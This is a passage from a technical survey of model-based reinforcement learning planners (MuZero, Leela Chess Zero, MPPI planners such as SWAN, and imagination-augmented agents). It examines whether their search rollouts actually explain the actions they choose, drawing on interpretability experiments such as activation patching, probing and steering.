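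The study provides real evidence that the generated images help people diagnose failures. The researchers knew the cause of each failure because they had created it, and the images helped participants find it. A reverse world model may not have been necessary, though. The models were trained only on an unchanged kitchen, so the generated images probably resembled that kitchen, and participants could look for the difference. A photograph of the kitchen before the researchers altered it might have worked as well, but no group in the study saw one. Singh and colleagues also hope that users will learn to control an agent by altering its surroundings. They did not test this, though they could have done so directly by letting participants put the missing object back.

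The image has much less support as an account of how the agent chose. DreamerV3's actor does not compare the kitchen in front of it with one it expected. The closest thing the agent has to an expectation is ẑ, the code that the dynamics predictor predicts before the observation arrives, and the actor doesn't receive ẑ. The image is also not a record of what the agent learned from, because such a record would have to be collected during training, as belief maps are. A more accurate caption would be "In training, the kitchen often looked like this before the agent took that action."

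## MuZero: choosing moves by searching a learned model

MuZero, like Dreamer, learns its own world model, but it searches that model before every move and uses the search to choose the move. Its predecessor, DeepMind's AlphaZero, mastered Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by searching future positions with a perfect simulator of the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) withheld the rules, so MuZero had to learn what follows from a move. It matched AlphaZero at all three games and set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games.

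### The three functions

MuZero's model has three parts:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

r^k, s^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k)

p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

The representation function h (the encoder) compresses the observations so far into a hidden state s⁰, an array of numbers. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes any hidden state and computes a value v for that state and a probability p for each action. Researchers call these probabilities the prior because the search starts from them.

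Applying g repeatedly produces a rollout. The encoder runs only on real observations, so every later hidden state is a prediction based on an earlier one.

### One search, step by step

MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The tree starts with one state, the root, which represents the current situation. Each simulation, or pass through the tree, is a rollout that starts at the root and adds one new state. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari. For every action a in every state s of the tree, it stores the number of visits N, the average return Q from those visits, and the prior P.

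**Selection.** Starting at the root, the simulation follows the action with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s, a))

ΣN is the total number of visits to all actions in that state. The factor c is about 1.25 in a small search and grows slowly in larger ones. Q favours actions that have done well so far, and the other term adds a bonus for actions with a high prior and few visits.

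**Expansion.** When the simulation selects an action that no earlier simulation has tried from the current state, g predicts the reward and the next state, and f predicts that next state's value and a prior over its actions.

**Backup.** The simulation adds the predicted rewards along its path to the value of the new state. It then updates the average Q of each action on the path and adds one to its visit count.

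After the last simulation, MuZero picks a root action with probability proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the action's visit count and T is a temperature. In Atari, T fell from 1 to 0.25 during training, which made the most visited action increasingly likely. The basic version of MCTS in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) returns the action with the most visits.

Suppose the robot at the fork can go left, right or back. It earns 1 if it reaches the exit before its battery runs out and 0 otherwise, so each value is its estimated chance of success. (When values have no fixed limits, MuZero rescales them to lie between 0 and 1.) The prior is 0.5 for left, 0.4 for right and 0.1 for back. Here are ten simulations, with made-up values for the new states:

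| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Score of back | First action | Value of new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.13 | Left | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.18 | Left | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.22 | Right | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 0.25 | Right | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.28 | Right | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.31 | Right | 0.7 |
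| 8 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | Right | 0.7 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.35 | Right | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.38 | Right | 0.7 |

All the scores start at zero, and in this example the tie goes to the action with the highest prior. The left corridor looks promising from its first state, but the next two simulations go deeper and return 0.4 and 0.2, which lowers the average for left to 0.4. By the fourth simulation, the growing bonus for right has given it the highest score, and its values then stay high.

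The final visit counts are 3 for left, 7 for right and 0 for back, so the robot most likely goes right, although the prior favoured left. It goes right 70% of the time when T is 1 and about 97% of the time when T is 0.25. Choosing by visit count is safer than choosing by average value, because one overly high evaluation can give a rarely tried action a high average.

### Which rollout explains the choice

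Seven of the ten rollouts went right, and each added a different state. A display could show a single line by following the most visited action at each step from the root. This line is a reasonable summary of what the search favoured, but the robot went right because of a comparison that also included the three rollouts that went left. If those three had kept returning 0.8, the robot would have gone left, whatever the line on the right looked like.

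The effect of editing one rollout depends on when it occurs in the search. If an experimenter changes the value from simulation 4, the first on the right, from 0.6 to 0, the search goes back to the left corridor. If each further simulation there returns 0.4, the final counts are 6 for left and 4 for right, and the most visited action has changed. A longer search would correct this, since three more simulations would put right ahead again, 7 to 6. Making the same edit to simulation 10 leaves the counts at 7 for right and 3 for left, because the result was already settled by then. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how Leela Chess Zero, a chess program with a similar search, stops searching once no other move can overtake the most visited one.

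The most visited line is also provisional, because MuZero searches again at the next step and may then choose a different continuation. Some programs reuse part of the old search. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess search that makes the position after the played move the new root, keeps the visit counts below it, and discards the rest of the tree. New simulations can still change which line is most visited.

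### Hidden states that need not depict anything

To train MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues took stretches of past play and ran the model forward five steps using the actions the agent had taken. They adjusted all three functions together so that the predicted rewards matched the real ones, the predicted values matched the returns, and the priors matched the visit counts of the searches made at the time. They did not train the model to predict what the agent saw next, and they write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

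This approach rests on an idea called value equivalence: a model is good enough for planning if it gives the right values, whatever else it gets wrong. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, made this precise. Let v_π(s) be the true value of state s under a policy π, and let ṽ_π(s) be its value if the model were the real world. The model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies Π if

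ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every state s and every policy π in Π

They proved that if Π contains every policy that never chooses at random, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. The model can therefore be wrong about features that don't affect reward. At the fork, for example, the walls could change colour at every step of a rollout and the robot would still plan perfectly.

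A hidden state may not correspond to any possible situation. MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it predicts a single next state for each action. The robot's corridor ended in a pit in half of the training runs. The model can give the corridor's last state a value that produces the correct average return of −1.5, but that state is neither the exit nor the pit. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, proved that a deterministic model can be sufficient for planning one step ahead even when the environment is random. They also showed that if the model can predict several possible outcomes, MuZero's usual training objective favours outcomes whose values are too close together. Rollouts from such a model would understate how much the return depends on luck.

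In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns its hidden states into pictures, using 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. The decoded boards were accurate for the first few steps of a rollout and blurry by step 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred or vanished. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the decoder could not show the ball even for the present state. Yet this agent averaged 359 points, close to the 383 of an agent trained without a decoder, and it could hardly have done so without tracking the ball. The hidden state probably contains the ball's position in a form that the decoder did not learn to decode.

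Some of the Gomoku rollouts could not happen in a real game, because MuZero checks the legality of moves only at the root and does not stop a rollout when the game ends. Guei and colleagues found simulated moves onto occupied points and moves played after one side had won. In one rollout, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the model still gave the search the correct value, a win for Black. Its values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of a game.

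Training the hidden states to be decodable does not seem to fundamentally change how MuZero plans. Hamrick and colleagues also trained versions that had to reconstruct observations, and found that most of them started learning sooner but ended at about the same level. Someone who wants to watch MuZero's rollouts can therefore add a decoder during training with little loss of performance. The search still uses the hidden states and their values, not the decoded pictures.

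### Unfamiliar policies and the role of the prior

Grimm and colleagues' guarantee requires a model to give correct values for every policy, including those the agent has never tried, but MuZero learns only from its own play. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how far the accuracy of MuZero's model extends. They trained 30 agents on cartpole, 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a small spacecraft) and 20 on Breakout, and compared each model's predicted rewards with the true ones.

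The error grew with the length of the rollout even for the agent's own policy, up to ten steps in cartpole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. He and colleagues then checked every sequence of eight actions in cartpole, and of four actions in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards. In cartpole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors about the policies the same agents learned later. A search is unlikely to find a better policy if the model underestimates how good that policy is.

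He and colleagues next tested how well the model supports planning without the other networks. They replaced MuZero's value estimates with random rollouts inside the model. They also ran the search with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability.

| Task | Search with a uniform prior | Search with the learned prior, compared with the prior alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Worked to some extent, but far worse than with the true model | Better, given enough simulations |
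| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better |

The prior normally saves time by pointing the search towards good actions. In MuZero it also keeps the search among the actions that the agent usually takes, where the model is most accurate. He and colleagues confirmed this in cartpole, where simulations that used the learned prior stayed closer to the agent's usual actions and had smaller errors. This is consistent with a proof, cited in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), that visit counts approximately solve an optimization problem that balances high search values against a penalty for moving far from the prior. The drawback is that the search may never try an action with a low prior. In the example at the fork, going back had a prior of 0.1 and received no visits, so the search would have missed it even if it had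 been the best choice.

Removing the value estimates isolates the model, but it also disables much of MuZero. With those estimates, He and colleagues' agents scored substantially higher using search than using the prior alone, throughout training and in all three tasks. The experiment therefore shows that the model's rollouts are unreliable on their own, but not that MuZero's search is useless.

The value estimates have a similar weakness. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action, ignores the prior and picks the action with the highest value. Scores fell sharply, even when the search used an exact simulator. In Sokoban, looking one step ahead at all five actions gave much worse results than following the prior with no search. The simulator's predictions were correct, so the errors must have come from the values of states that the agent would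 rarely have reached.

Averaging over many rollouts removes some of the errors. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that the model overestimated some states and underestimated others, so the average was more accurate than a typical single estimate. Their agents kept improving with larger searches in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, where the models were poorer, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

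### How much the search changes the action

MuZero uses search for three purposes. During training, the search's visit counts are targets for the prior, and the search also chooses the actions that produce new experience. After training, it chooses the agent's actions. Hamrick and colleagues separated these uses on eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man with changing mazes, Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. They scaled the scores so that an untrained agent is at 0% and full MuZero is at 100%.

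| Search used for learning targets | Search used to act during training | Search used to act after training | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. An agent that had trained with full search but then acted on the prior alone still reached 90.3%. The median conceals large differences between tasks:

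| Task | Score without search after training |
|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6% |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 87.7% |
| Sokoban | 88.1% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 92.5% |
| Cheetah | 94.8% |
| Simplified Pac-Man | 96.8% |
| Hero | 100.3% |

Without search, the score fell sharply only in Acrobot and Go. In Go, the share of games won against a strong amateur-level program fell from 72% to 40%. In Sokoban, the share of unsolved puzzles rose from 3% to 15%, a loss that looks small in the table but would matter a great deal if failures had serious consequences.

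Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar contrast. In Atari, the prior alone performed well, and the benefit of further search levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. They suggested that the model might be less accurate in Atari, which would explain the difference. But when Hamrick and colleagues gave their agents an exact simulator in place of the learned model, the median score rose by only about 2 percentage points. By the end of training, the prior may already include most of the improvement that search could provide in these games.

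MuZero's rollouts determine its action because they produce the visit counts it uses to choose. But in many states the prior alone would probably have picked the same action. These experiments do not show how often, because they compared scores rather than actions, and two different actions can be equally good.

Rollouts can still influence the action when the prior and the search agree. If the prior at the fork had favoured right, as the search did, deleting the search would not have changed the action, but rollouts that showed a pit on the right would still have sent the robot left. Editing the rollouts is often a more useful safety check than deleting them, because an overseer wants to know whether the agent would have responded to a predicted disaster.

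Hamrick and colleagues tested agents from 2020, but more recent work also finds that the benefit of search varies, even between states of the same game. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) studied AlphaZero-style agents in games that keep moving while the agent searches. They trained a small network, called a gate, to choose whether each search lasted one, two, three or four frames, with 32 simulations per frame. In Tetris, the agent with the gate scored 45.6, compared with 27.6 for the best fixed search length. In Pac-Man, the scores were 2,370 and 2,149. The gate chose the shortest search on nearly empty Tetris boards, where almost any placement works, and usually chose longer searches on crowded boards.

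A long search does not always mean the choice was hard. In Pac-Man, the gate selected the longest searches when the ghosts were far away and the agent could safely wait. These agents also had a perfect simulator, and Muppidi and colleagues left learned models such as MuZero's to future work.

In this design, the rollouts drive only one action in four. A search lasts four frames, and the agent can't stand still during that time, so it takes three actions straight from its policy network while the search runs. The search treats those three actions as given and chooses the fourth, so the search tree doesn't explain the first three.

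## Leela Chess Zero's policy network: a policy distilled from search

In most of the tasks that Hamrick and colleagues tried, MuZero lost little when it acted without search, because its prior had already learned to imitate the search. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program that learns in a similar way, but it searches with the real rules of chess, while MuZero uses a learned model. It is the strongest chess engine built around a large neural network. Its network can also play alone, and researchers have looked closely at how it picks a move without rollouts.

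### From visit counts to a policy

Distillation trains a network, the student, to reproduce the output of a slower procedure, the teacher. Leela's teacher is a tree search. During training games, the program searches before each move, and if the search visits move a N(a) times from position s, the target for that move is its share of all the visits:

t(a) = N(a) / ΣN

The network's policy head, the part that outputs move probabilities, computes its own probability p_θ(a | s), where θ stands for the weights. Training changes the weights to lower the cross-entropy between the two:

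L(θ) = − Σ t(a) · ln p_θ(a | s)

The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the shares of visits.

The search at the fork in the maze ended with 3 visits for left, 7 for right and 0 for back, so the targets are 0.3, 0.7 and 0. The robot's prior was 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives a loss of −0.3 ln 0.5 − 0.7 ln 0.4 = 0.85. With a softmax output, the gradient for each action's raw score is its probability minus its target: 0.2 for left, −0.3 for right and 0.1 for back. Subtracting these from the raw scores once changes the probabilities to about 0.39, 0.52 and 0.09, so the network now gives right the highest probability without searching. More steps would bring the loss down towards 0.61, its minimum for these targets.

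Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 100 million weights. Large language models use the same design, but Leela's network processes the 64 squares of the board instead of words. A value head, trained on the results of the games, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) rate the policy head alone above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most human players.

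### The teacher's tree and the student's move

When Leela plays with search, the policy head only supplies the prior, and the rollouts determine the move, as in MuZero. The policy head can also play alone, in which case its only input is the position. Editing an old search tree would then change the move only if the network were trained further on the edited tree, as with Dreamer's actor.

The teacher's searches explain the weights only in aggregate. Training keeps the visit counts and discards the tree, and very different trees can produce the same counts. A search that found a pit on the left and a search that found a slightly longer route there could both end with visits split 3 to 7. The weights also combine targets from an enormous number of positions, which may not include the one now on the board. Jenner and colleagues add that the network they studied learned from searches by an earlier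 Leela network. Running a search with the present network to explain its move therefore produces a tree that played no part in its training.

Such a tree is a post-hoc rollout. It could still predict the student's move well, since the student was trained to agree with searches. How well it does depends on how the student generalizes, and the student may have learned to do some of the searching itself.

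### Looking ahead inside a single pass

A network could match the visit counts by recognizing patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, without working out what happens next. Jenner and colleagues looked for signs that Leela's network does more than this. They count each player's turn as one move, so the first and third moves are Leela's and the second is the opponent's reply.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They removed puzzles that a weaker Leela network could solve, since these might need no look-ahead, and puzzles the full network failed to solve. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White mates by moving a rook to h4.

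The researchers first used activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the changed board. If the winning move lost probability, the original activations had held information the network used to choose that move.

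In the middle layers, the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) mattered far more than almost any other. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among squares unconnected with the first move, the third move or the change to the board averaged only 0.55.

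They then traced how this information reaches the first move. Transformers pass information between squares through attention heads. Each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that set how much each square takes from every other square. In one head in layer 12, the square of the first move often draws heavily on the square of the third. Setting that weight to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

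Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the "rook heads" from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, blocking the heads for the piece that makes that move cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to use these heads to compute what a piece would do after it arrives.

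Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate model that reads the network's activations. Given the square of the first move, the probe predicted the square of the third with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a network with random weights reached 15% accuracy, so the probe could not have been solving the puzzles itself.

The first two experiments test the network by intervening on its internals, and they are good tests because the edits are narrow and the controls are strong. They show that information about a future move affects the present one. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, so the results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only the winning line, and did not test whether the network compares lines, as a search does.

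### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined how far ahead the network looks and whether it compares alternative lines of play. Probes could find the square of the fifth move and, much less reliably, the seventh, for which accuracy was low but still above that for a random network. Those seven moves are four of Leela's own and three replies, and Cruz considers this close to the network's limit.

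The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The layer-12 head that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and Leela then played elsewhere, especially when this led to checkmate. It mattered much less when the three moves went to three different squares. The same head carried information from the fifth move when the later moves followed the same pattern. The network may have learned a mechanism for particular sequences, such as sacrifices, which it can apply at different numbers of moves ahead.

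To test whether the network compares lines of play, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good lines to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities. Patching the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as one would expect if the network compared the two. In the fork example, the equivalent would be an edit that spoils the end of the left corridor and makes the robot more likely to go right.

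Cruz warns that the experiments cannot determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction may not matter much for predicting an edit's effect, since the later moves influence the first either way. It matters more for unfamiliar positions, where a general procedure should keep working but a collection of patterns might not. The experiments also show no sign of a full search tree. Probes can decode the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of Leela's own moves.

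### Solutions that disappear before the output

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the network often does not play a winning move even when its internal look-ahead finds one.

They adapted the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped early. To read the policy after a given layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the policy head. This needs no training, whereas a trained readout might learn to copy the final answer. The policies were playable at every layer. In a tournament among them, the rating rose from 351 for the input alone to 1117 at layer 11, 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network.

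In some puzzles, the winning move was the favourite in a middle layer but not in the output. Here is one in which Black can give up the queen on f1 and force checkmate on the next move:

| Policy read after | Queen takes on f1 | Quiet queen move to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final layer | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The network plays the quiet move and loses a won game, a case that Sandmann and colleagues call a forgotten puzzle. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played, which shows that it can handle the rest of the line. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3%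 the network plays a quiet move instead. Several other Leela networks also forget solutions.

The researchers repeated the earlier experiments on these positions to test whether look-ahead had failed and a middle layer had found the right move by luck. Patching gave the same pattern, with the square of the third move important in the middle layers. Cutting the single weight in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and in the example above it lowered the probability of the queen sacrifice from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

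These results show that look-ahead still operates, but not that it produced every forgotten solution. To check this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting the weight removed that move from first place in 29.9% of them. Cutting a second head's corresponding weight as well raised the figure to 44.4%, while a matching control reached only 7.5%. These figures are lower bounds because information can travel by other routes. But in many of the remaining puzzles, the solution in the middle layers might have come from pattern recognition alone.

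### Value estimates and safe play

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network plays. The policy head has no access to these estimates, because getting them requires making each move on the board and running the network again, which is already a one-step search.

At the puzzle position, the two heads largely agree. The value head gives an average 21.6% chance of winning and 36.3% chance of losing. After the correct move is played, the chance of winning rises to 75.6%. In the example, it rises from 1.4% to 99.8%. Citing the 97.0% as proof that the network "knew" the right move would credit it with a rollout it never ran.

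Sandmann and colleagues suspect that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. Most sacrifices in ordinary games are mistakes, so a network that assigns them low probability will usually be right. To measure the preference, they used hand-written scoring terms from an old version of the chess engine Stockfish, such as king safety and the threats each side makes. In ordinary positions, the last few layers shifted probability towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

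They then tested the cause by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's activations. They calculated which direction at layer 13 made the network do more to reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way. On 10,000 general puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, a better result than random directions gave on average. At one fixed strength, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the larger collection, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting.

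This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. It is weaker evidence that steering simply removes an override, because with the same steering the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggression, so a more aggressive network will solve more of them whether or not an override is removed. More direct evidence for the override comes from steering at layer 2 towards attacking the opponent's king. About three quarters of the resulting gain on recovered puzzles appeared only in the final layer, where the correct move had previously lost its probability.

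### What the search would have played

Another possible explanation for the forgotten puzzles is that the training search also preferred the quiet moves, and the policy network accurately learned to imitate it. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running that search on every puzzle with its original settings, which typically took about 860 visits.

In the forgotten puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the solution, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of them. The student's median probability for the solution was 15.9%. In 77.5% of these puzzles, the policy read one layer before the end was closer to the search's target than the final policy was, whereas on solved puzzles the last layer usually brought the policy closer to the target.

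These searches used the student's own network, not the earlier one that produced its training data, so they do not exactly reproduce the original teacher. With agreement this high, an earlier network's search would probably have found most of the solutions too. The positions most likely never occurred in training, but if they had, the loss would have pushed the network towards the winning move.

An explanation of the student's choice based on the teacher's rollouts would therefore be badly wrong. For the queen sacrifice, a display built from the search would most likely show Black taking on f1 and mating, while the student moves its queen to c8. Even if the display also showed what happens after this quiet move, it would give no reason to choose the move. The rollouts are accurate about chess and show what the student was trained to play, but they misdescribe how it chose its move.

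Putting the search back changes the move. The researchers ran the engine with different limits on the number of positions it could evaluate and recorded how often it played the first move of the solution:

| Positions evaluated | Forgotten puzzles, normal network | Forgotten puzzles, policy read one layer earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
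| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The zero in the first row follows from how the researchers selected the puzzles. In the rest of that column, rollouts overcome a bad prior, but more slowly than they would with the earlier layer's policy. Averages across a whole game can hide this, because a policy that agrees with its search in most positions may still differ from it in the few that decide the game. So an overseer cannot assume that the network alone will do what the full engine did in testing.

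### Planners that keep a learned policy beside the search

Leela's two ways of playing use the same network at different times. Many recent robot controllers use a planner and a learned policy together at every step, and the two can diverge during training. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this the policy–planner mismatch in *Fast World Planner*.

A robot's actions are usually continuous, such as the force at each joint, so the planner cannot build a tree with one branch per action. A common alternative is model predictive path integral control (MPPI). It samples many short action sequences, some at random around its current plan and some from the learned policy, and runs each through the world model. To the predicted rewards it adds a value estimate for the last state, which gives a return R. Each sequence then gets a weight proportional to

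e^(R/λ)

where a smaller λ concentrates the weight on the best sequences. The planner averages the sequences with these weights, samples again around the average, and repeats this for several rounds. The robot carries out the first action and plans afresh.

Here the rollouts drive the action, but the chosen action may not appear in any of them. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar by steering 30 degrees left, with a return of 7, or 30 degrees right, with a return of 5. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the average is 23 degrees left, which may clip the pillar. Later rounds can correct this, but a single average represents two separate routes poorly. Kong and colleagues' planner, SWAN, keeps several groups of sequences separate so that it can follow each route.

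The mismatch arises in the value estimate. The system trains its value function on experience that the planner collected, but calculates the value of later states as if the learned policy, rather than the planner, would act from there. At the fork, the planner always takes the corridor worth 7, but if the policy chooses each corridor half the time, the value function learns a value of 6 for the fork. The planner may then choose a different room worth 6.5, even though going to the fork would have been better. The errors also affect the policy when it learns from those values.

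One remedy is to train the policy to imitate the planner, as Leela's network does. But the planner's output changes as the model and value function improve, so plans saved earlier in training go out of date. In *GEM-MPC*, Serra-Gomez and Moerland (2026) point out that replanning from old states takes a lot of computation and may not help. If the current value function is overconfident, the new plan can settle on a bad action where the old plan left several actions possible.

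Their system uses a gate so that it learns from a saved plan only when the current value estimates rate that plan above what its learned copy of the planner would do. It also trains two policies, one that closely imitates the planner's most likely actions and another that looks for better actions nearby. Each policy guides its own MPPI search with half the sampling budget, and the robot acts on the plan with the higher predicted return. Serra-Gomez and Moerland report better results than earlier planners with less computation. The gate still depends on the value function, so if the value estimates are wrong enough, the system could learn from a bad plan or skip a good one.

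SWAN trains the policy on the planner's whole sequence of actions, rather than mostly on the first action as earlier methods did, so that the policy can suggest complete plans. It also shifts the training target towards the sequences with the highest predicted returns, but penalizes the policy for moving too far from the planner. Over three training runs on 13 simulated humanoid tasks, SWAN averaged 688 with four rounds of planning, while PO-MPC, a rival method, averaged 604 with eight.

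Kong and colleagues also varied the number of rounds in a test on a simulated running dog. SWAN did almost as well with four rounds as with eight, despite using half as many rollouts, because its policy already produced plans close to those that further planning would have found. A version that only imitated the planner gained more from the extra rounds.

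## Imagination-augmented agents: learning how to read one's own rollouts

MuZero and SWAN use hand-written rules to choose actions from rollouts. MuZero counts visits, and SWAN weights action sequences by their predicted returns. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) introduced I2A, an agent with no such rule. It runs a world model before every move and passes the rollouts to a neural network, which learns by trial and error how to interpret them.

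### From five rollouts to one action

The main test was Sokoban, in which the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent sees the board as an image and has five actions. It chooses each move in six steps:

1. The world model starts one rollout for each of the five actions. In the standard version, a rollout lasts five steps.
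2. After the first step of each rollout, a small network called the rollout policy picks the imagined actions.
3. An encoder reads the predicted images and rewards of each rollout, from the last step back to the first, and turns them into a vector of 512 numbers.
4. An aggregator joins the five vectors end to end, which gives 2,560 numbers.
5. A separate image-processing network, the model-free path, processes the real image of the board.
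6. The final layers combine the results of steps 4 and 5 and output a probability for each action.

With m for the model-free path, E for the encoder and F for the final layers, the policy is

π(a | o) = F( m(o), E(τ₁), …, E(τ₅) )

The rollout policy is a distilled copy of the agent, trained to match I2A's action probabilities from the current image alone. Using the full agent would be too slow, because every imagined step would need five more rollouts. A rollout therefore shows roughly what the agent would do after a given first move, though the copy is imperfect and the real agent runs new rollouts at every step.

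Weber and colleagues first trained the world model on recorded play by a partly trained agent, then froze it. They trained the encoder, the model-free path and the final layers jointly by reinforcement learning.

### What a rollout means to the policy

A planner that adds up predicted rewards is designed to count a rollout that ends in a pit against that rollout's first action. I2A has no such rule, so a predicted disaster makes an action less likely only if training has given the encoder and the final layers weights that produce this effect. The numbers the encoder outputs also have no fixed meaning. If an engineer reversed the sign of all 2,560 numbers and of every weight that the next layer applies to them, the agent would choose exactly as before.

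Weber and colleagues chose this design for two reasons. Learned models make mistakes, so predicted rewards can be wrong. A rollout can also contain something useful that earns no reward, such as the solution to part of a puzzle.

Their second test, a simplified Pac-Man, shows how much an agent's use of a rollout can depend on its training. They trained one world model for the game and separate agents for five tasks with different rewards. Eating a power pill earns 10 points in one task and costs 5 in another, so the same imagined picture of the player eating a pill should lead one agent to seek the pill and the other to avoid it. In this case, anyone who knows an agent's task can guess its response, which can't be determined from the picture alone.

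### Sokoban with good and faulty models

I2A solved far more Sokoban levels than standard agents, which have only the model-free path:

| Agent | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | Under 60% |
| Larger standard agent, with slightly more parameters than I2A | 70% |
| I2A with five-step rollouts | 85% |
| I2A with fifteen-step rollouts | Above 90% |

The best agents take about 50 moves to solve a level, so a five-step rollout rarely reaches the solution. It can still show that a push would leave a box stuck against a wall. I2A solved 87% of levels with about 1,400 model steps per level, while a Monte Carlo tree search needed about 25,000 steps in a perfect model to reach the same rate.

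I2A's extra performance might have come from its larger network or longer computation. To check this, Weber and colleagues trained an agent with the same architecture but replaced its world model with one that returned the current image. This copy-model agent had as many trainable parameters and did as much computing, but it solved far fewer levels, so the predictions themselves must have helped.

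How much the predictions help depends on the task. In the regular version of the simplified Pac-Man, the copy-model agent scored 919 and I2A scored 859, so the predictions brought no visible benefit. In a version that rewards hunting ghosts, the copy-model agent scored 33 and I2A scored 334.

Weber and colleagues then gave I2A a smaller and worse model of Sokoban. Boxes vanished or appeared twice in its rollouts, and the errors built up from step to step. I2A still did about as well as before, finishing slightly ahead of the agent with the good model. The researchers attributed this lead to chance, though they could not rule out that the noise had helped training.

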